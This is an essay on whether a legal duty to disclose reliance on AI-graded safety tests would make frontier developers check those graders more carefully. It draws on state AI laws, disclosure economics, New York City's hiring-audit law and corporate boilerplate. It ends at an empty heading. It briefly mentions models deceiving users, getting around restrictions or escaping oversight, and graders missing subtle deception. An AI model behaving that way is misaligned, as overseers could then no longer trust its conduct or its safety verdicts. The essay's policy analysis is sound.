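# Would mandatory disclosure stop AI developers from relying too early on AI safety judgments?

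## What a duty to disclose reliance on AI safety judgments is supposed to do

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and bad conduct before they release it. The tests produce far more text than people can read, so developers give part of the work to other AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists model evaluations and safety research among the sensitive tasks that developers give to models internally. Anthropic has also had its model Claude review its risk report. When an AI system grades the tests or reviews the report, a conclusion that a model is safe may depend on whether another model can be trusted to judge it.

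One proposed remedy is mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another party. Food labels and company accounts are familiar examples. A developer would have to report when a safety conclusion rests on the work of an AI system, but could still rely on that work. Supporters hope that developers who must disclose their reliance on AI will rely on it more carefully. The duty might instead mostly help people establish, after something had gone wrong, who had relied on which AI judgments.

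### The terms and a worked case

An *AI safety judgment* is a conclusion, reached wholly or largely by an AI system, about whether an AI system is safe. *AI-produced safety evidence* consists of test results, grades, analyses or reviews that an AI system made and that someone uses to support a safety conclusion. *Premature reliance* means letting an AI judgment settle a safety question before there is good evidence that such judgments are dependable on that question.

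Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and runs it through 10,000 test conversations, many of which give it a chance to deceive a user or get around a restriction. An older model from the same developer grades the transcripts and reports no serious misconduct. Staff read a random 50 and agree with every grade. The people who decide on the release see one line, "no serious misconduct found", and approve it. The grades are AI-produced safety evidence, the one-line verdict is an AI safety judgment, and the developer relies on it to approve the release.

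Reading 50 transcripts is a weak check. If the grader had missed serious misconduct in 100 of the 10,000, a random sample of 50 would contain none of those 100 about 60% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, a clean sample of 50 rules out only a miss rate above roughly 6%, or nearly 600 transcripts. So the staff's agreement does not show that the grader is dependable, and the reliance is premature. It might not have been premature if the developer had first planted a few hundred known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and measured how many the grader caught.

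Under this definition, AI grading is not wrong in itself. Reliance can be premature even if the new model is safe and the older one graded it correctly, because it depends on what the developer knew when it decided. This is one reason outsiders find premature reliance hard to see.

### Three things "check" can mean

People who want disclosure as a check on developers may want different results. The duty might prevent a premature release, if a developer knows it must report how many transcripts its staff read and has them read 2,000 instead of 50 before it decides. It might get the decision corrected quickly, if a regulator notices the figure of 50 in the week of the release and the developer withdraws the model until people have read more. Or it might establish who is responsible, if an accident happens fourteen months later and investigators find in the developer's own filing that it relied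 on an AI model's verdict to approve the release.

Only preventing premature reliance keeps the public from being exposed to its risks at all. Correcting it quickly shortens the exposure, but this helps little if the harm comes fast or cannot be undone. Assigning responsibility comes too late to protect anyone already hurt, though it may change what the next developer does.

This leads to two views of why the duty is valuable. One is that it has an *effect beforehand*, because the developer decides differently when it knows it must report the decision. The other is that it provides *accountability afterwards*, because people can use the report to find errors, assign responsibility, punish or change rules once the decision has been made. A single duty could do both, but the two aims call for different designs. To influence the decision, a report should be short and prominent, and someone should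 be waiting to read it. Accountability afterwards requires full, dated, well-preserved records, and it matters little if nobody reads them until there is an accident.

### From the developer's record to the developer's next decision

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explained how transparency policies work. They argued that publishing information changes little unless the people who receive it use it in choices they already make, and the organisation that disclosed it notices those changed choices and adjusts its conduct. Adapting their account to AI safety judgments and adding a step at the start gives a chain of five links.

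The developer must first record that it relied on an AI's judgment. In the invented case this is harder than it sounds, because no one person decided to trust the grader. An engineer set up the grading, a manager summarised it and a committee read the summary. Unless somebody writes down at the time that the verdict depended on the older model, this may be hard to establish later. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, gives much the same reason for documenting serious incidents in advance: the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of one.

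Next, someone summarizes the record for outsiders. The statement "We assessed 10,000 transcripts using automated and human review" is true of the invented case, but it would also be true if people had read 5,000 of the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of the review people did.

Then a reader has to find the statement and understand what it implies. Few people will see the significance of a figure of 50 out of 10,000 unless they know a little about sampling and have reason to question the grader. The reader also needs a way to respond, because understanding the problem does not by itself change what the developer does. A regulator can ask questions or open a case, a customer can delay buying, and a journalist can write about it.

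In the last link, the developer anticipates the response and decides whether more human checking is worth the effort. It may do this before its next release or, if it thinks ahead, before the current one. Disclosure can influence that decision beforehand only if all five links hold. Holding the developer accountable afterwards requires only the first two links and someone who reads the disclosure later.

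### The developer's sum

A simple inequality shows what the developer is weighing. It is an illustration and no more; nobody has measured its terms. The developer skips human checking when

$$C > r \cdot a \cdot B + q \cdot d \cdot F$$

C, on the left, is the cost of checking. The first term on the right multiplies r, the chance that the reliance is reported, by a, the chance that someone understands the report in time, and B, the loss their objection would cause the developer. The second term multiplies q, the chance that the AI judgment is wrong, by d, the chance that investigators trace the error to the reliance, and F, the sanction. The first term represents the effect of disclosure beforehand, and the second represents the effect on the developer of expecting to be held accountable afterwards.

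Suppose, using made-up figures, that reading a transcript takes 15 minutes. Reading all 10,000 then takes 2,500 hours, which costs $250,000 at $100 an hour and takes ten readers about six weeks. If an objection would cost $2 million in delay and lost business, the chance of reporting is 0.9, and the chance of a timely, competent reader is 0.05, the first term is $90,000. Suppose also that the grader has a 5% chance of being wrong, that someone would trace such an error 30% of the time, and that the sanction is $1 million, the most that California's law allows for one violation. The second term is then $15,000. The total of $105,000 is less than the $250,000 cost of checking, so the developer skips it.

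Stricter reporting barely helps at this point, because raising r from 0.9 to 1 adds only $10,000 to the first term. Raising a from 0.05 to 0.2 instead lifts that term to $360,000, and the developer now checks. Getting the same result from punishment alone would take a sanction of almost $11 million. These figures are only illustrative, but r and a multiply each other whatever the figures are, so a duty that guarantees a report does little beforehand if hardly anyone can read it in time.

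The prospect of an objection matters much more to a sincerely overconfident developer than the prospect of a penalty does. In the sum, q is the developer's own estimate of the chance of error, and a developer that relies prematurely is likely to be one that trusts its grader. If it puts that chance at one in a thousand, the second term shrinks to $300. The first term stays the same, because a reader can object to thin checking whether or not the verdict was right.

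The inequality leaves out developers' other reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous model, which would make checking more attractive than it implies. Its terms are also not independent. A duty that raises r will probably raise d as well, since a written admission of reliance is just what an investigator would look for.

### "Trust but verify"

The American laws enacted so far grew out of the argument for disclosure in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. Their report set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". It argued that developers know most about their own systems, so the state should draw on that expertise by requiring them to publish information to clear standards,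 and should make sure that somebody independent can test what they publish. The report took its precedents from consumer products and energy policy, and it also recommended protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, describes the dilemma that disclosure is meant to ease. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. In the meantime, disclosure produces evidence that informs later rules.

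Helping legislators write a better rule next year is a respectable aim, but it is not the same as stopping a hasty release. A report can achieve that aim even when nobody looked at the release it describes. The legislature did not promise more. It wrote in the statute's opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Verifying AI-produced evidence also poses a practical difficulty, because an outsider who does not know that a model did the grading has no particular reason to test the grader.

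### What current rules require

None of the three state laws explicitly requires developers to report AI-produced safety evidence. One measure in the European code comes close, though indirectly. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves open whether developers must report it.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets round the company's oversight. The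 developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

So the developer has to disclose how far third parties took part in the assessment, but not how far AI did. In the hypothetical case, it could write that it had assessed 10,000 transcripts and found no serious misconduct, and that no third party was involved. If it implied that people had done the grading, it might violate the ban on materially misleading statements, which has a good-faith exception. If it didn't mention the grader at all, none of the required contents would reveal the omission.

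Timing and secrecy make an objection even less likely. The transparency report is due before the release or "concurrently with" it, so a developer can comply by posting the report on release day, and any objection would then come after the release. The quarterly summaries do not depend on a release, so they are better suited to catching reliance early. But they are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The value of a in the inequality then depends on a few officials.

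The New York State Senate's later *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely copies California's law. It repeats the list of framework topics and the list of contents for the transparency report, including the item on third-party evaluators, and also keeps the quarterly summaries confidential. Its transparency and reporting sections contain nothing on AI-produced evidence. The more promising difference is a new office in the state's financial regulator, which will have rulemaking authority when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). That office might be able to add a question about AI graders without waiting for the legislature.

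Illinois went further on verification. The act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 made it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. The act also keeps the regular summaries of risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

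An auditor could well come across the older model's grades. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the one the governor signed, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted ones, and requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. But the auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework. If that framework allows a model to grade safety tests, an auditor can find full compliance in the invented case without checking whether the older model graded them well.

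The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Charnock and colleagues quote Measure 7.1 of the code, which requires the report to cover the model's past and expected uses, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring disclosure of reliance on AI safety judgments, but it puts the disclosure in the report on the model that does the evaluating. In the invented case, the older model's report would mention that the developer uses it to evaluate other models. The new model's report would describe the new model's own uses, so a reader would have to connect the two reports to discover that the developer had used the older model to judge the new one's safety. The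 measure also doesn't require the developer to report how much a safety conclusion depended on that use.

Elsewhere, the European Commission text calls for signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. It exempts these lighter-touch evaluations from the code's fuller standards for testing, but signatories must still complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. An automated test need not involve an AI grader; a simple script can mark multiple-choice answers.

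The newest commitment in the United States is an accord that the White House launched on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president prefers working with the companies to regulating them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covers the companies' meeting with the administration's AI task force. They have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives January dates for the control standards and the board reviews.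 The control standards could require auditors to find out who or what graded a developer's safety tests, but press accounts of the accord leave unclear whether they will.

### What researchers have proposed

Charnock and colleagues try to fill part of this gap. They observe that neither California's law nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about the models they use internally, and they offer 15 example questions on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Several come close to covering AI safety judgments. One is about the kinds of task that internal models perform, such as AI evaluations. Another is about how long the models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). A third is about what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the machinery that produces new models) a human expert reviews, and how.

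That question on human review is one of four that they would put first, because they think these bring significant benefit at little cost or risk to the company. The other three cover the worrying behaviours that a developer monitors and how it plans to respond, the broad differences in capability between its internal and public models, and the safety measures for the internal ones. They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in use, with a general summary for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators or trusted evaluators. They prefer a regular report to a section in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Developers publish a system card only when they release a model, so uses not tied to a particular release, including evaluation work, could go unreported.

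Their case for disclosure draws on both views of its purpose. To argue that disclosure would affect developers before they report, they cite research by Vinten and colleagues, who found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. This is suggestive, but an auditor is certain to come and has the right to inspect the work, while a published report may attract no such reader. Their argument from accountability is more direct. They concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a developer reports, but reply that the reports still create a written record that regulators can use if the claims later turn out to be incomplete or misleading.

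Charnock and colleagues apply the question about human review to the training pipeline, but with a small change it would fit the invented case. Applied to the safety tests, it would have produced an answer of 0.5%, which an official could easily understand and compare with last quarter's figure. It would still need to be paired with a question about what evidence the developer had that the grader could be trusted with the other 99.5%.

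## How a reporting duty changes what developers investigate and record

A developer can report how reliable its AI grader is only if it has tested the grader. A reporting duty therefore affects what a developer chooses to investigate as well as what it discloses, and it may lead the developer to disclose more but investigate less.

### Why silence is not enough

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that seems to make a reporting duty unnecessary. In a simple example, five developers have graders that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for quality, and each developer knows its own score and can easily prove it. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only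 the developer with a 1 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the argument on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in pairs of a sender and a receiver. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would reveal it.

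More than 90% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed their number, but only 44.5% of those with a 2 did. Senders benefited from hiding a 2, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when the number was hidden. These receivers knew that senders hid 1s, but they underestimated how often senders revealed 2s and 3s, so they guessed too high. Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce receivers' losses. Telling both players the true number after every round did help, and by the last 15 rounds those receivers had almost stopped guessing too high. Statistics on how all the senders had behaved, shown near the end, made no measurable difference.

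People who read safety reports get no such feedback, since nobody tells them later what an unreported grader missed. Regulators may be more suspicious than the undergraduates in the experiment, but the undergraduates knew that the sender had a number. A regulator who reads that 10,000 transcripts were assessed may not know that a model graded them, or whether anyone ever tested that model.

### How a duty can discourage testing

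*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how dangerous their products are until they pay to find out. Even buyers who reason perfectly then cannot tell whether a silent firm found a bad result or never investigated, so unravelling fails. A duty to reveal results stops firms from hiding bad ones, but it also gives them less reason to investigate.

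In a simplified example with invented numbers, 30% of AI graders are poor, and a developer can find out whether its grader is poor by planting known examples of misconduct among the transcripts. This test costs $100,000 for half of developers and $500,000 for the other half, whose systems are harder to test. If outsiders know that a grader is poor, its developer loses $1 million from delay and lost business. If they know it is good, the developer loses nothing. If they are unsure, the loss is proportional to how likely they think it is that the grader is poor.

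Suppose there are 100 developers and no reporting duty. The 50 with the cheap test run it. Of these, 35 publish a good result, and 15 find that their grader is poor and keep quiet. The other 50 do not test, and 15 of them have a poor grader without knowing it. So 30 of the 65 silent developers, about 46%, have poor graders, and silence costs each of the 65 about $462,000. If the law makes developers report every result, only those that have not tested can stay silent. Outsiders then put the chance that a silent developer has a poor grader at 30%, and silence costs that developer $300,000.

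| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the $100,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer may keep a bad result quiet | $462,000 | $238,000 |
| Developer must report any result | $300,000 | $400,000 |

Without a reporting duty, the test saves a developer more than $220,000. With the duty, testing leaves the developer $100,000 worse off, because the 30% risk of having to publish a bad result cancels the expected gain from a good one. So no developer tests, and outsiders lose the 35 good results they would otherwise have seen.

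Polinsky and Shavell's own result is less extreme. Some firms still buy information about their product's risk under the duty, because it helps them set a better price. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, since a duty gives buyers all the information firms have but leads firms to acquire less. In their basic model, the choice of rule makes no difference if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

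Their firms cannot use what they learn to make the product safer, but a developer often can. Suppose that a developer with a poor grader can repair it for $200,000 before the release, and that outsiders do not hold a repaired fault against it. Under the duty, testing costs $100,000 plus a 30% chance of the repair bill, or $160,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for not testing. On these figures, the duty deters testing only if a repair would cost more than about $670,000. The duty should therefore discourage testing most for faults that nobody knows how to fix, such as a grader's inability to recognise a subtle kind of deception. It should also discourage testing more if the developer has to publish early failures that it has since fixed.

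The model applies less well to a duty to report reliance itself, because a developer can hardly avoid knowing that it uses a grader, even if it can easily avoid learning how often the grader errs. The developer can still decide that its use falls outside the duty.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it covers their hiring tools. An employer that screens candidates with certain automated tools must have an independent auditor check them every year for racial and sex bias, post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers a tool only if it will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.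 Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how each uses the output.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues would not call the remaining employers violators, because an employer without an audit might use no such tool or might have judged its tool exempt, and an outsider cannot tell. They named this condition "null compliance".

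The 5% of employers with a posted audit is not a compliance rate, but other evidence suggests that some employers deliberately withheld audits. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools that the law covered and then declined to post them. The published results also look suspiciously good. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases is that a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 80%, although auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, would be. Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but posting one could help somebody sue, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day rather than post it.

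One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs, though it still used them elsewhere. The reporting duty therefore changed the employer's behavior before any disclosure. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and no law requires employers to audit those recruiters.

A longer search gave a similar result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which would make it harder to hold employers accountable later.

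Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. The department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

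That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. No new count of posted audits yet shows whether employers have responded.

### Authors who use AI

Academic journals provide a second case, in which the duty covers far more people and almost no one enforces it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI in writing, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76, or about one in a thousand, that disclosed AI help with the writing. In the first quarter of 2025, statistical signs of AI use were about 40 times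 as common as disclosures. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, so there is no sign that the disclosure requirement restrained it.

The factor of 40 probably overstates the concealment. The method estimates AI use across a group of papers and cannot distinguish light polishing, which an author might think too minor to mention, from wholesale drafting. Many authors may not have known the rules. The disclosure rate also rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, and norms in some fields have changed considerably since then.

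Evidence from New York City's agencies, which report their algorithmic tools each year under a different law, is more encouraging. A city spokesman told City & State (2026) that the March list was the longest yet. However, state auditors had just criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, and a longer list may only mean that agencies use more of them. A city agency also probably loses little by listing a tool, whereas an author who admits to using AI may invite doubts about the whole paper.

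### What admitting to AI use costs

Those doubts are well founded. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports a series of experiments covering managers, professors, analysts and investment funds, among others. People had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not mention it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use, so concealing it is risky.

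*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about a researcher who handed part of a project to either a language model or a doctoral student. Participants thought using the model was less moral, expected less accurate work, and trusted the researcher less to run later projects. Nobody had told them whether the researcher checked the output. They were also members of the public, and an AI regulator might be less troubled by automation itself.

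If regulators and customers react in the same way, the penalty could undermine the incentive that disclosure is supposed to create. When a developer decides how much human checking to do, the prospect of an objection encourages more of it, because more checking makes an objection less likely. But a penalty for using AI at all applies however carefully the developer checked, so the developer can avoid it only by hiding the AI's part or by not using AI.

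A developer could hide its reliance on AI safety judgments without lying, by having an employee sign off on each batch of the AI's grades and calling the process human review. An employer can similarly declare that its hiring software only informs a recruiter. Developers also write many of the definitions that determine what they must report, and Anthropic has reworded its own risk thresholds.

Giving up AI checks would make a developer look more honest but could be more dangerous. Suppose that five of the 10,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct. Staff who read a random 500 have only about a 23% chance of finding any of the five. A grader that reads all 10,000 and catches 80% of such cases would find four on average. If its misses were unrelated to one another, it would almost never miss all five. But the misses may well be related, because a grader that overlooks one kind of deception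 will tend to overlook it every time, so a developer should want both checks. A reporting duty that stigmatises the grader could leave the developer with only the staff's review of 500 transcripts. Surgeons were similarly tempted to turn away risky patients when states published their patients' death rates.

One remedy is to ask the same questions about human review: how many transcripts people read and how many planted examples they caught. Readers could then compare the two methods instead of assuming human review is safe.

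### What makes avoidance harder

The most direct way to prevent deliberate ignorance is to require the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, a duty to disclose the results would do no harm. In practice, regulators control only part of what firms investigate. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A rule that made developers plant 300 known examples of misconduct would have the same weakness, because a developer could choose examples that its grader easily detects. Someone else would have to choose the examples and replace them as models changed.

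Fixed questions address the problem of scope. "Did an AI system grade any of these tests?" leaves less room for interpretation than a duty to report "substantial" reliance, and a blank answer is easy to spot. The companion question about the grader's reliability is still necessary because, as Mirończuk points out, disclosing AI use does not show whether anyone evaluated the output properly. A developer that must answer "Have you measured how often this grader is wrong?" can still say no, but it can no longer give the impression that it has. If a regulator treated "no" as a failed test, staying ignorant in the earlier example would cost $1 million instead of $300,000, and even developers facing the $500,000 test would run it.

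Somebody must also be able to discover false answers. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out what a firm knows, for example by issuing subpoenas and compelling testimony under oath. Employees can supply the same knowledge sooner. New York City's council has been considering AI bills that include bounties for whistleblowers, which the US Chamber of Commerce opposes as part of an overlapping set of penalties, according to testimony by Tomkowitz (2026) in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. An employee can reveal that the company shelved a bad result, but not what a test it never ran would have shown. And if the law doesn't require developers to disclose their use of AI graders, an employee who sees one left out of a report may have no violation to expose.

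The illustrative calculation in the previous section put r, the chance that a developer reports its reliance, at 0.9. If developers disclosed as rarely as authors did in early 2025, r would be nearer 0.025, and the threat of an objection would be worth $2,500 to a developer instead of $90,000. Quadrupling the chance of a competent reader would raise that only to $10,000. The true value of r is surely higher for a handful of closely watched companies than for hundreds of thousands of authors. If developers had to answer a fixed question and faced some risk of exposure, 0.8 seems plausible for disclosing that a model graded the tests. The chance of their reporting the grader's error rate would be much lower, unless the law also required them to measure it.

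## Why required statements turn into standard wording

A developer that must report its use of AI graders will probably be reusing its wording by the third or fourth report. American companies have already done this when describing the risks to their business. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, has required a section of "risk factors" in annual reports. Before that, companies needed one only when they offered shares or bonds for sale. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes the 2009 section by the gun maker Remington Arms, which warned that an economic downturn could hurt its results and that acts of God could destroy its inventory. Both warnings are what lawyers call boilerplate, and would have been true of almost any manufacturer in almost any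 year.

### How boilerplate forms

A lawyer drafting a risk factor has little to gain from writing a new sentence. A sentence already used in hundreds of filings has got past the SEC's reviewers and perhaps a court, while a new one might contain an admission that nobody noticed.

The threat of lawsuits makes disclosures longer. Investors can sue over a foreseeable problem that a company left out, so companies have strong reasons to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). They don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost, so listing one takes only another vague sentence, while leaving it out could lead to a large settlement. General warnings can also help protect a company's forecasts from shareholder suits.

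A company can usually defend a general warning more easily than silence, but vague wording still carries some legal risk. Credit Suisse paid $70 million in 2011 to settle a suit in which shareholders had cited the SEC's criticism of the bank's risk factors. In 2015 investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair because its section on competition had not named its rival Overstock.

Companies copy one another for similar reasons. If every competitor warns of cyberattacks, a company that doesn't will look careless after an attack. Deleting an old warning is also risky, because if the event happens a few months later, plaintiffs can use the deletion as evidence. Keeping an outdated warning is safer, since hardly anyone sues over one.

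### What companies wrote between 1996 and 2013

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured standard and repeated wording in 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year, and as carried over if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Boilerplate and carried-over text both tripled, and the number of words in sentences repeated word for word within one report rose from 800 to almost 3,300.

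A statistical method that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together showed that three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls (a company's checks on its own accounting) and fair value (estimates of what its assets are worth). The amount of text on each rose sharply when a new rule on it took effect. The SEC's rules on risk factors and internal controls did not cover companies outside the United States, and 16,038 reports by those companies had almost no text on either subject and showed no growth in it.

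| Part of the annual report (medians) | Boilerplate | Carried over from last year | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 1.3 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 4.3 |
| All subjects outside compliance | 23% | 65% | 18.9 |

By this measure, risk factors contained only slightly more boilerplate than ordinary subjects did. They stood out because companies repeated their own old text and gave hardly any numbers. The measure probably understates copying between competitors, since a phrase that every bank uses would still be used by fewer than 75% of all companies.

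The internal-controls text shows that a precise rule can produce even more boilerplate than a loose one. The law specified fairly exactly what companies had to declare, and they kept close to the wording of the standard. After a 2007 change let auditors combine two of their reports, the median length of this text fell from a peak of 3,900 words to about 2,100, which suggests regulators can shorten standard text by requiring less of it.

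Companies with little to report wrote the least informative text. The riskiest fifth were already describing their risks voluntarily before 2005. The safest fifth added more when the rule took effect, but their text had more boilerplate and fewer numbers. Requiring developers to disclose even trivial uses of an AI grader would probably produce many similar reports. Exempting trivial uses would prevent this, but developers could then argue over the threshold, as New York's employers did.

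Dyer and colleagues did not test whether readers found the longer reports less useful. In *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, Miller (2017) warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings. New rules also do not always increase boilerplate. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) studied more than 15,000 companies from 42 countries outside the United States. When international accounting standards became compulsory, annual reports grew longer but contained less boilerplate.

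### What readers can still learn

The amount a company writes about a risk can be informative even when each sentence is standard wording. Campbell and colleagues counted risk-related words and found that companies facing greater risk wrote more, and that they gave more space to the kind of risk they faced, such as debt or lawsuits. When a section contained more such words than investors had reason to expect, the share price tended to fall around the filing date. The amount is less informative for AI safety, because there are only a few leading developers to compare and they have short histories.

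Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific the risk-factor sections were in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They calculated the share of words that named a person, place or organisation or gave a percentage, sum of money, time or date, which averaged about 5%. Share prices moved more in the three days around the filing when these sections were more specific, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. Sums of money and dates mattered most, while names had no statistically significant effect.

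Hope and colleagues also found that companies with more research to protect wrote less specifically, and that specificity had a detectable effect only among companies that reported no research spending. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they will have a commercial reason to keep safety disclosures general. A regulator should therefore prefer questions whose answers give competitors little help.

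Specific wording can also reassure readers more than it should. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which specific details about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the risk felt more knowable. A developer could similarly reassure readers by explaining in detail how its grader might fail, even if it had never tested the grader.

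Repetitive text can be useful because readers can learn from changes to it. The best evidence comes from *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), which compared American companies' reports with their earlier ones from 1995 to 2014. Over the following year, an investor who bought shares in companies that had left their text alone and bet against those that had changed it would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than ordinary risk would explain. With changes to the risk factors section alone, the figure was as high as 1.88 points a month. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone.

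Investors were slow to notice. Baxter International, a medical-equipment company, mentioned the Food and Drug Administration 71% more often in its February 2010 annual report than in the previous year's, and its Colleague infusion pump nearly three times as often, but its share price did not move. In April and May the *New York Times* reported that the agency was tightening its rules on such pumps and then that Baxter was recalling its own, and the shares fell more than 20% in about two weeks.

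Cohen and colleagues found no reaction to changed text on the filing date in general, although the two other studies detected small reactions then. The difference may be that readers can see a section's length and specificity from the new report alone, but have to find the old report to see what has changed. As Cohen and colleagues point out, financial tables print last year's figure beside this year's, and investors do not seem to make the same comparison with text. A safety regulator could require developers to mark every change since their previous report. Without those marks, a delay like the one at Baxter would be too long to stop a hasty release, though an investigator could still find the altered sentence later.

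### Anthropic's October 2026 filing

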